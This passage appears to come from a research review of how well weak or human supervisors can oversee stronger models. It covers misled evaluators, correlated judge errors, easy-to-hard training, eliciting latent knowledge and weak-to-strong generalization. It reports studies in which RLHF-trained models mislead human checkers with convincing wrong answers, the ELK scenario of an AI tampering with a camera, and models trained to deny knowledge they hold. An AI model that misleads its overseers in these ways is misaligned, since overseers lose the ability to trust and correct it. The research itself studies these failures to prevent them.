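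A checker like this gets less accurate on hard problems even though its own behavior stays the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones at every level of difficulty. When a model is right 90% of the time, the person's verdicts are 87% accurate, and 95% of the answers they accept are right. When the model is right only 30% of the time, the verdicts are 69% accurate, and 49% of the accepted answers are right. If a developer trained on those accepted answers, about half the training examples would be wrong. Lexin Zhou and colleagues give their results for people mainly as curves and don't say whether the participants accepted the same wrong answers.

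### When the answers become more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, kept the questions fixed and changed the model that answered them. They paid 35 people to judge answers to two-choice questions about long passages, allowing three minutes per question. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned a bonus. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the model went through reinforcement learning on a reward designed to imitate human approval. For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained for the task and one trained on general human preferences.

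| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss after the model was trained. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both times, so the change there comes from how it presented its wrong answers. Before training, people caught most of these errors, but afterwards they approved most of the errors on passages. Ignoring sampling error, the rule for averages below one half implies that at least 30% of the wrong answers in the first row were traps after training, and at least 40% in the second. Approval of wrong programs stayed just under half, which is compatible with errors that voting would correct.

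Evaluators' mistakes on the programs were far from independent. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 between people's ratings and the truth, and of 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's. If people's errors were independent given whether a program was correct, the second figure would be only about 0.49², or 0.24, so evaluators were evidently responding to something besides correctness. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and whether a program passed its two simplest tests predicted their ratings better than whether it was correct, with a correlation of 0.59. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on unusual ones would mislead most evaluators.

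The experiment's account of where the misleading answers came from is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog. In the passage task, the reward models weren't given the passage. The model being trained got such a short piece of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could improve its score only by sounding right. When they gave the full text to the reward models and the model being trained, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the study with people.

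The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it doesn't undermine the measurements of how often people are misled. People who had three minutes and saw a fluent argument for a false answer approved it about two-thirds of the time. The supervisor's input x is a question together with an answer, so p(x) can shift towards convincing false answers even if the questions stay the same.

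### How well models check hard problems

Developers increasingly use language models as supervisors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check solutions from all of them. As problems got harder, the models became less likely to accept correct solutions, but their success at rejecting wrong ones didn't consistently rise or fall.

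The main reason appears to be that a checker often solves the problem itself and compares the results. On a hard problem, its own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct solution that doesn't match. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of correct solutions involved this kind of mistake. Such errors waste good training data, but they don't directly train the student on anything false.

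The checkers' ability to reject wrong answers depended much more on which model had written them. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B, a strong one. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas the stronger model's mistakes appeared in consistent arguments. Each checker gave its single most likely verdict, which would be the same if it were asked again, so 83% of Qwen3 32B's wrong solutions were traps for Qwen2.5 72B. A supervisor therefore becomes less reliable as its student improves, even on problems of the same difficulty.

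Yefan Zhou and colleagues measure a checker's performance by averaging how often it accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. On hard mathematics, this average levelled off at about 65% as checkers became more capable. On hard reasoning problems, it was below 50% whatever the checker's ability, which means that checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Cannings and colleagues' guarantee requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, but on these problems their sum averaged more than 1.

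That last result is partly circular, because the researchers defined difficulty by how often the same 15 models solved a problem. The hard band covered success rates from 10% to 30%. The reasoning problems are multiple-choice, and with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Models must therefore get many problems in this band wrong at least as often as a guesser would, and a checker that shares the common misconception will approve the wrong answer. Such problems do mislead these models, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are among problems that people find hard.

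The models ranged from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, all well behind the current frontier. In an additional test, models that reason at length also accepted right answers less often as problems got harder. Longer reasoning helped overall and changed how well they rejected wrong answers.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a model makes errors that others don't, a developer can correct them by consulting other models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on about 5,000 judgments that people had also made, drawn from seven benchmarks. They compared two classifiers, which output only probabilities, with three language models from different companies. The two kinds of system work very differently, so they might be expected to make different errors.

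Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often language models repeated the errors that two classifiers had made most confidently. The models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for one classifier and 86.5% for the other, compared with 50.3% and 47.9% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. A better supervisor makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to correct by asking another supervisor.

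Some of this agreement between models may reflect a difference between their standards and people's. The benchmarks include ratings of essays and chatbot replies, where the human label is an opinion. On most of these benchmarks, the language models and one of the classifiers gave lower scores than people did, which could reflect unwritten rating conventions. The correlation is therefore strong evidence that models deviate from people in the same direction, but weaker evidence that they share false beliefs.

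Questions with definite answers show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy overall, but models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The errors clustered in probability calculations and in topics where scientific knowledge is changing. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that check whether citations are genuine, checkers with similar false-alarm rates tended to make the same errors, so combining them added little independent evidence.

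People and models seem to differ more from each other. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares the summaries that each finds hard to rate. Model judges had more trouble than people rating consistency, while people had more trouble rating coherence. A mixed panel might therefore catch some traps that people or models alone would miss, but average ratings can't show whether either group would outvote the other's mistakes.

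### Labeling hard problems many times

None of these studies measures how the share of traps changes with difficulty. The usual data don't allow it because, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) notes, most existing datasets of judgments contain a single annotation per item. One label per question is enough to estimate average accuracy, but an average above one half is compatible with almost any share of traps.

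Two labels per question can't always show whether a set contains traps, which are questions where labelers lean towards the wrong answer. The hard questions in the running example include traps. A second set has none if labelers are right 50% of the time on half its questions and 90% of the time on the rest. In both sets, single labels are right 70% of the time and two labelers are both wrong on 13% of the questions (for the second set, 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.13). The labelers' errors are therefore equally correlated in the two sets.

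More labels per question make the two sets easier to tell apart. With 11 labelers per question, at least nine will be wrong on 6.3% of questions in the set with traps, but on only 1.6% in the other. In a sample of 500 questions, that is about 31 compared with 8, too large a difference to be due to chance. The traps would be even easier to detect if they fooled 90% of labelers instead of 70%.

A researcher would therefore collect about a dozen labels on each of several hundred hard problems whose answers are still unknown to everyone involved but will be established later. Suitable problems include programs awaiting a full set of tests, mathematical claims awaiting a formal proof, and medical cases whose outcome will become clear. The labelers would have to work without conferring or asking the same chatbot, because borrowed answers would make random errors look systematic. The researcher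 would also have to rate each problem's difficulty in advance, using a measure that doesn't depend on these labelers' answers.

If few problems had a large majority for the wrong answer, Cai and Wei's shared boundary would be a reasonable approximation, and the main question would be how many labels to buy. If many did, a developer would need a student that resists learning its supervisor's mistakes, or true answers from another source. Running the study at three levels of difficulty, with 500 problems at each and 11 labels per problem, would take 16,500 labels and show whether harder problems are mostly noisier or mostly more misleading.

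## How far training on easy problems carries

Developers have more reason to train only on easy problems when hard ones mislead the supervisor more often. The covariate-shift view predicts that this will work if the easy labels are correct and the student can extend the rule behind them. Easy training problems should then be about as useful as hard ones, even for a student that will face only hard ones. Researchers can test this prediction on benchmarks with answer keys at every difficulty level, but their results conflict.

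### Ten easy examples against ten hard ones

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. In their main experiments, they put eight or ten solved questions in the prompt, a method called in-context learning that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They compared easy examples, hard examples and no examples, and always tested the model on hard questions. Their measure of success is the supervision gap recovered:

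(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after that kind of training. Suppose a model gets 48% of college questions right with no examples, 56% with college examples and 54% with high-school examples. The supervision gap recovered is then (54 − 48)/(56 − 48), or 75%.

They used four data sets. ARC contains science questions from American schools, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. The other two were GSM8K and MMLU's high-school and college questions in science, mathematics and computing.

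| Data set | Easy training questions | Hard test questions | Gap recovered | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by school grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC, by expert rating | 1 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC, by cognitive skill | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 |
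| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 |

Hase and colleagues' main result is that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gap. These percentages have wide margins of error because the gap is small. In the invented example, two more percentage points of accuracy would raise the figure from 75% to 100%. They call the results statistically significant, but for MMLU and StrategyQA the p-value for a difference from zero is 0.08. The evidence is strong for school science and only suggestive for the other three data sets.

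The pattern held across several variations. On MMLU, models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered close to 100% of the gap. Recovery also stayed high when difficulty was defined by smaller models' performance rather than a human measure. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on 160 questions recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every data set except GSM8K, where training on easy problems did worse.

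The model recovered less of the gap when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college questions, it recovered 97% of the gap with training examples from high school, 74% with eighth-grade science, and 57% with third-grade science. The fall from 97% to 74% may partly reflect a change of subject, since the eighth-grade examples came from ARC, which has no questions on computing. The fall from 74% to 57% is better evidence about difficulty because the third-grade examples also came from ARC.

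A student trained on easy questions could recover the whole gap, matching one trained on hard questions, and still get nearly half of the hard questions wrong. With ten randomly chosen examples, Llama 2 70B got 57% of the high-school and college questions right, compared with 48% with no examples.

Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and they don't claim to have taught it new skills. To check that the examples did more than show the answer format, they tried trivial questions in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on which examples they used. If they are right, pretraining works like the restriction to rules of the form y = ax², under which one correct label was enough to fix the answer for every square. Easy examples then only have to select a rule the model has already learned. They would be much less useful for a problem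 the model doesn't already know how to solve.

### Training a judge instead of a solver

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on easy problems to judge solutions. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics with five difficulty levels. They supplied solutions for levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, and only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

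Sun and colleagues first trained solvers from the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematical language model. On a 500-problem test covering all five difficulty levels, solvers trained only on solutions to easy problems scored 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points below solvers trained on solutions from every level. The researchers then used the easy problems to train a reward model that scores each step of a solution. For each test problem, the solver generated many solutions, and the system chose the final answer by a vote weighted by their scores. Weighted voting beat an ordinary majority vote, by a larger margin on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter system reached 52.5% on the whole test.

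Sun and colleagues expected judges to generalize better than solvers because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Scoring individual steps may also help, because a solution to a hard problem can be a longer chain of steps that each resemble steps in easy solutions. In that case, a judge that scores each step faces less covariate shift than the solver.

They also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, where the solver attempts problems and learns from the scores it receives. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter solver under one learning algorithm.

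| Questions and rewards used in practice | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Hard questions, with correct final answers | 34.0% | 9.2% |
| All questions, with correct final answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| Easy questions, with correct final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| All questions, with correct final answers for easy ones and the easy-trained reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |

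Training on easy questions gave better results on the hard test than training on hard questions, even though the hard questions came with correct answers. One likely reason is that the solver rarely got the hard questions right, so it received few rewards to learn from.

The gains on hard problems are tiny, so this is weaker support for training on easy problems than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems and 238 easy ones. The best method solved about seven more of the hard problems than the original solver did, and about 41 more of the easy ones. In a second experiment, which started from a solver trained on better solutions, the best accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three problems. Reinforcement learning mostly improved the solver on the problems for which it had correct labels.

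The method also helped with programming. Sun and colleagues used a judge trained only on introductory problems to pick the best of 16 programs for each task. This way, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when it wrote a single program. It also solved three of the 100 competition-level problems, up from one.

### Ten bands of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues tested the idea on a much finer scale and found little generalization from easy to hard questions. They used six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks), and MuSR (questions about long stories). They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bands by difficulty, as estimated with item response theory from the answers of more than 4,000 models. They then fine-tuned a model on one band at a time and tested it on the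 other nine.

These experiments used seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and compared each trained model with its own performance before training. Most of the gains were in difficulty bands close to the training band. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest band improved on neighbouring bands, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the scale onwards. When the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large enough, training sometimes left a model less accurate than before. The benefit of training on hard data likewise faded on easier questions, and on BBH such training made models worse at easy questions.

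On ARC, almost no combination of training and test bands changed accuracy much. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models generalized moderately well across bands, but the Llama models didn't for most bands.

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar pattern in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, using seven difficulty bands. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition mathematics and GSM8K, and a small chess model on chess puzzles, and compared each model with one trained on the same number of problems of mixed difficulty. Models generally did best when the training and test problems were about equally difficult. In the chess experiment, the benefit extended further across the difficulty scale.

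### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because the two teams used different comparisons. Suppose a model gets 60% of the hardest questions right before training, and 61% after training on either easy questions or other hard ones. By Hase and colleagues' measure, easy training has recovered 100% of the supervision gap, but by Kordi and colleagues' measure it has added one point, which looks like almost no generalization. Kordi and colleagues didn't measure how much a model gains on new questions from the difficulty band it was trained on, so their results don't show how large the supervision gap was.

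The difference between base and instruction-tuned models may explain the results on ARC. Llama 2 70B rose from 86% to 92% with ten random examples, probably because a base model needs examples to work out what to do. Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to answer questions, so there may have been little left to gain from training on any difficulty band. This doesn't explain the results on MMLU-Pro, where only training on nearby bands helped, so easy questions were worse training data for the hard end of the scale.

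Kordi and colleagues put more weight on the definition of difficulty. Their model-based scores correlate weakly with most human measures. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps, for example, is 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. One question in their hardest band, from a third-grade test, asks what happens to a rolling ball if a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The answer is that it speeds up, but Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. If human measures label such questions easy, the easy and hard sets in earlier studies overlapped in difficulty for models, and the gap between them was smaller than it seemed.

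Ding and colleagues report better agreement between people and models. They asked people which question in each pair was harder, and the majority's choices matched the model-based ranking well on GSM8K. Many participants had trouble ranking questions from ARC and from Winogrande, a test of common sense. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's team had selected the models whose rankings best matched people's, so some of the agreement results from that selection.

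The two definitions select different kinds of hard question. A language model may be able to answer a question that is hard for people by using knowledge from pretraining, and training on easy examples can elicit that knowledge. The hardest questions for models are those where their existing knowledge is inadequate or misleading. If training on easy examples works by eliciting existing knowledge, it should help least on those questions, as Kordi and colleagues found.

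The measure of difficulty that matters most for supervision is how often people label each question correctly. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues used it, and school grade and number of steps are only stand-ins for it.

The definition of difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Hase and colleagues got similar results with a model-based measure. Ding and colleagues found that gains depended on training and test problems being similar in difficulty, even for competition and chess problems, whose ratings came from human successes and failures.

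The number of difficulty bands matters too. With two or three, the average easy question may not be much easier than the average hard one, while with ten, researchers can compare the easiest and hardest questions directly. Hase and colleagues' result for third-grade questions is consistent with Kordi and colleagues' finding that training transfers less well across larger gaps in difficulty. But more bands don't always cover a wider range. All the MATH problems in Kordi and colleagues' study came from level 5, so Sun and colleagues would have counted even the easiest band of them as hard.

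The training methods also differ in how much they can damage a model. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, and Hase and colleagues' fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Kordi and colleagues updated every parameter. They made five passes over each band, which ranged from about 76 questions for MuSR to about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. When they trained on the answers and solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse. They avoided this by using correct solutions written by models instead. Fine-tuning can therefore harm an instruction-tuned model through the style of the solutions alone, so a score below the starting point may not be due to the gap in difficulty.

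No study has varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would train base and instruction-tuned models using Kordi and colleagues' ten bands, both in context and by fine-tuning, and compare each with a model trained on separate questions from the target band. Until then, the safest reading is that easy labels are good for eliciting what a student already knows but become less useful as the jump in difficulty grows.

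### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Developers now often train models by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which of these problems to choose when the budget covers only a tenth of them. They measured difficulty by how often the model solved each problem before training, then trained it on either the easiest or the hardest tenth.

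Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. With eight attempts, a model that solves a problem half the time gets a mixed result 99% of the time. A model that solves it 99% or 1% of the time gets a mixed result about 8% of the time.

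The table shows the results on GSM8K, with gains in percentage points on new problems from the same data set. The last two columns give the share of training steps with mixed results.

| Model | Gain, easiest tenth | Gain, hardest tenth | Mixed results, easiest | Mixed results, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 34.2 | 3.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 39.4 | 7.8% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 6.6% | 40.2% |
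| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 40.3 | 20.9% | 55.2% |

The first three models gained much more from training on hard problems than on easy ones. But Llama 3.1 8B started out much weaker at these problems, so it could still learn from the easy ones, and it gained almost as much from them as from the hard ones. Easy problems seem to do badly here mainly because the model soon solves them every time, rather than because it learns a rule that doesn't extend to hard problems.

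These results don't count against training on problems that are easy for the supervisor, because every problem in GSM8K is grade-school arithmetic that people can label reliably. "Hard" means only that the model often failed. A developer can look for problems that are easy for people to check but hard for the student to solve. It is less clear whether training on them carries over to much harder problems. Pikus and colleagues gave the trained versions of Qwen3 4B eight attempts at each of 15 competition problems. The version trained on hard problems solved six, and the version trained on easy ones solved five, as did the original model.

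Problems that are too hard give the model no reward, but easier versions of them can help. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes a method that rewrites such problems in simpler forms so that the model sometimes succeeds and can learn. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. This is a more direct kind of easy-to-hard training, because each easy problem is built from a hard one.

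*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that rewards of this kind work only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that they usually capture a narrow notion of quality. A reliable check gives correct labels on hard problems as well as easy ones, so the developer needn't avoid the hard ones. The difficult jump is then from problems that a computer can check to those it can't, such as whether a research plan is sound, and none of these experiments tests it.

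### Hard problems that already have answers

All these studies score the student on hard problems whose answers somebody already knows. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones. Their largest increase in difficulty was from third-grade science to college courses. The models were also much weaker than today's best, so the experiments don't show what happens when a student is stronger than every available expert.

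The students may also have seen the answers during pretraining. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule this out, and Hase and colleagues suspect that Qwen 72B had trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. If a base model has memorised the answers to hard questions, a few easy examples that prompt it to answer could recover the whole supervision gap without the model extending any rule, which would exaggerate Hase and colleagues' result. An instruction-tuned model that already gives its memorised answers would have little room to improve, which could shrink the gains that Kordi and colleagues measured. Hase and colleagues recommend testing on private questions, or on questions collected after the model's pretraining data.

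New questions would fix the memorisation problem, but experts would still have to supply the answers, so a student that had learned to predict the experts would score as well as one that had learned the truth.

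## Whether the student learns the truth or the supervisor's judgment

Correct easy labels fit the true rule T and the supervisor's rule S equally well, so collecting more of them won't show which rule a student will apply to hard problems. That depends on the student's tendencies, unless the developer can find examples where the two rules disagree.

### A reporter that predicts what people would say

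*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the video correctly, but people who see only the video would think the diamond was safe.

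The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would answer all the training questions correctly. The "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the forecast video and the actions, and gives that answer. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

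The two reporters have the same training loss, so it isn't clear which one training would produce. If people make a predictable mistake in the training labels, the simulator reproduces it and fits the labels better than the translator.

The argument concerns only facts that the model already uses. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what a model knows, but two of their criteria are that some feature of its calculations reliably tracks the fact and that this tracking improves its predictions. A student without such a feature can't report the truth, however well the developer trains it.

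A developer can create some examples where S and T differ. Someone who secretly tampers with the camera knows what happened even if observers don't, and someone who plants a flaw in a proof knows that the proof is invalid. Labels from these people would penalise a reporter that predicts what an ordinary observer would conclude. But a reporter could still fit the labels by predicting what the best-informed person would conclude, and it would then miss any tampering or flaw that relies on something nobody understands.

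### Would training favor the truth?

A penalty on complexity might favor learning the truth, because a direct translator only has to locate a few facts in the predictor, whereas a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, while the translator's grows with how differently the predictor and people represent the world. If the predictor represented a room as a vast collection of atoms, counting the people in it could take a longer program than imitating a person.

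For the student to learn the truth, the true rule must also be simple enough to outweigh any systematic errors in the labels. Suppose a learner picks the rule that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the rule and a list of its exceptions. In the earlier example, reviewers mislabel the 2% of easy proofs that hide a gap behind "clearly". With 10,000 labels, the true rule has 200 exceptions, which take about 1,410 bits to list, while the reviewers' rule has none. The learner therefore picks the reviewers' rule unless it takes at least 1,410 bits more to describe than the true one. Real training doesn't minimise description length exactly, but it involves a similar trade-off.

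Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to make training more tolerant of such errors. For example, the developer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. They think the choice between two reporters that fit equally well is probably the more fundamental obstacle.

They also consider several forms of regularization, which means adding a penalty during training to discourage unwanted solutions. Each one exploits a difference between the two reporters, and they give a case in which each could fail:

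- **Computing time.** The translator can reuse the predictor's calculations, while the simulator has to reason from the video. But if the training questions need only simple human reasoning, the simulator may be faster.
- **Reading late results.** The predictor may work out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so the developer could penalise reporters that wait for the video. But a thief might start by rigging the camera to show the diamond whatever happens. What people will believe is then settled before the theft.
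- **Inconsistency.** In two nearly identical break-ins, the tampering might be visible in only one. A simulator would report tampering only in that one, and a person comparing the answers might notice. But a reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent.

They are more hopeful about penalizing computing time and inconsistency than about penalizing complexity. They also can't rule out that some dataset or consistency check would give the translator a large enough advantage.

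A later contest drew 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary even when the video stays the same, since a simulator's answers depend only on what people see. But a simulator could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among stories that fit the video. The organisation awarded 32 prizes for ideas that overcame its existing counterexamples, and published new counterexamples to the main types of proposals.

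These arguments are about the worst case, where a method counts as a failure if anyone can describe a plausible situation that defeats it. They show that nobody has found a penalty that guarantees the student learns the truth, but they don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

Another reason for optimism is that the truth may already be salient in a pretrained model. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to draw out that representation. But a model trained on human writing also represents what people believe, and Burns and colleagues warn that imitating supervisors may be easy for future models. Experiments are needed to find out which representation is more salient.

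### How much of the gap students recover

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude. They summarise each result with the performance gap recovered:

(Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the student has recovered a third of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

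| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | As students get larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size | Falls |
| Choosing between chatbot replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No clear improvement |

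The chatbot task is the closest to how developers use human judgments, and it had the worst results. An extra round of training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

A student that recovers part of the gap may still have learned many of its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to new questions. Hunter Lang and colleagues' error formula implies that, on yes-or-no questions, a student gives the true answer more often than the supervisor's answer only if it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. In the example above, suppose the student is right on 90% of the questions that the supervisor gets right and repeats 60% of its errors. The student is then 75% accurate but agrees with the supervisor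 81% of the time. Burns and colleagues found this pattern in their ordinary students, which in many cases agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right.

The student copied more of the supervisor's errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Stopping when accuracy against the true answers peaked would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on language tasks and 5 on chatbot replies, but a developer without true answers can't identify that peak. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and advises against training the student for too long.

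Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with an auxiliary confidence loss. The student trains towards a blend of two answers:

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

Here 1 means yes and 0 means no. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the supervisor answers no and one of the largest students answers yes, the target is a 75% probability of yes once α reaches 0.75, so the supervisor's label can no longer reverse the student's answer by itself. To stop the student from giving one answer to everything, the method counts as yes the half of each batch to which the student assigns the highest probabilities of yes. This works because about half of the true answers are yes.

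With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, agreement fell below accuracy, so those students repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. But the method helped little when the two models were close in size, and sometimes it did harm. It also reinforces the answers the student already favors, including any misconceptions it learned in pretraining.

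Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly all of these experiments, but some of the students later trained by Guo and Yang, and by Jeon and colleagues, did worse than their supervisors. The 2023 finding that a student can outperform its supervisor still holds, but a developer can't assume that a given student will.

### Reading the truth from inside a model

A student that gives its supervisor's answers may still represent the true ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They found that training the models on weak labels, which contain errors, made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. Probes fitted with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy before this training, and new probes fitted the same way averaged 78% after it. This was not far below the 82% that the models reached when trained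 on correct labels.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Belrose and colleagues separated the two rules by training "quirky" models to make systematic errors in one context but not in others. They then fitted probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, to see whether the probes tracked the truth or the models' faulty answers. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover correct answers even when the model's output was wrong.

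This is good evidence that a model can give false answers while still representing the true ones. But quirky models still need to represent the truth in the contexts where they answer correctly, and a student trained only on faulty labels has no such context. A probe fitted on easy questions is also subject to the same ambiguity as a student, so its success depends on how the particular model represents the answers.

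Researchers have since tried other ways to find out what models know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without reading activations. *Split Personality Training* describes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

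*MechELK* (2026), a preprint, claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive. To rely on such a method for hard problems, a developer would also need to know how often it reports something false as knowledge. Researchers can measure that only where they already know the answer. Also, knowledge planted by fine-tuning may be easier to find than knowledge a model developed on its own.

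### Which shifts reward models cross

Quirky models learn a faulty rule because researchers train them on it. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied which rule a model learns from examples with good labels. They trained reward models to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on different kinds of instruction. They built 69 such shifts between training and testing, mostly using LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023.

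Reward models generalized well across some large shifts. One trained on Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about American history, where guessing would give 50%. Another trained on easy visual pattern puzzles (presented as text) was 75% accurate on much harder ones. From these results alone, Clymer and colleagues might have concluded that the models had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

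They tested that conclusion directly with their other shifts, in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually goes along with it. The models did much worse on these. They preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. They also favored responses that repeated common human misconceptions and reasoning errors.

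Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a rule that needs no fine-tuning, which picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. Across the test data, the reward models agreed with this rule 70% of the time but were right only 66% of the time. Their choices therefore matched resemblance to internet text better than they matched instruction-following. This matters for the choice between S and T because the training labels didn't teach the misconceptions. A student can acquire something like human judgment from pretraining even if its supervisor labels every training example correctly.

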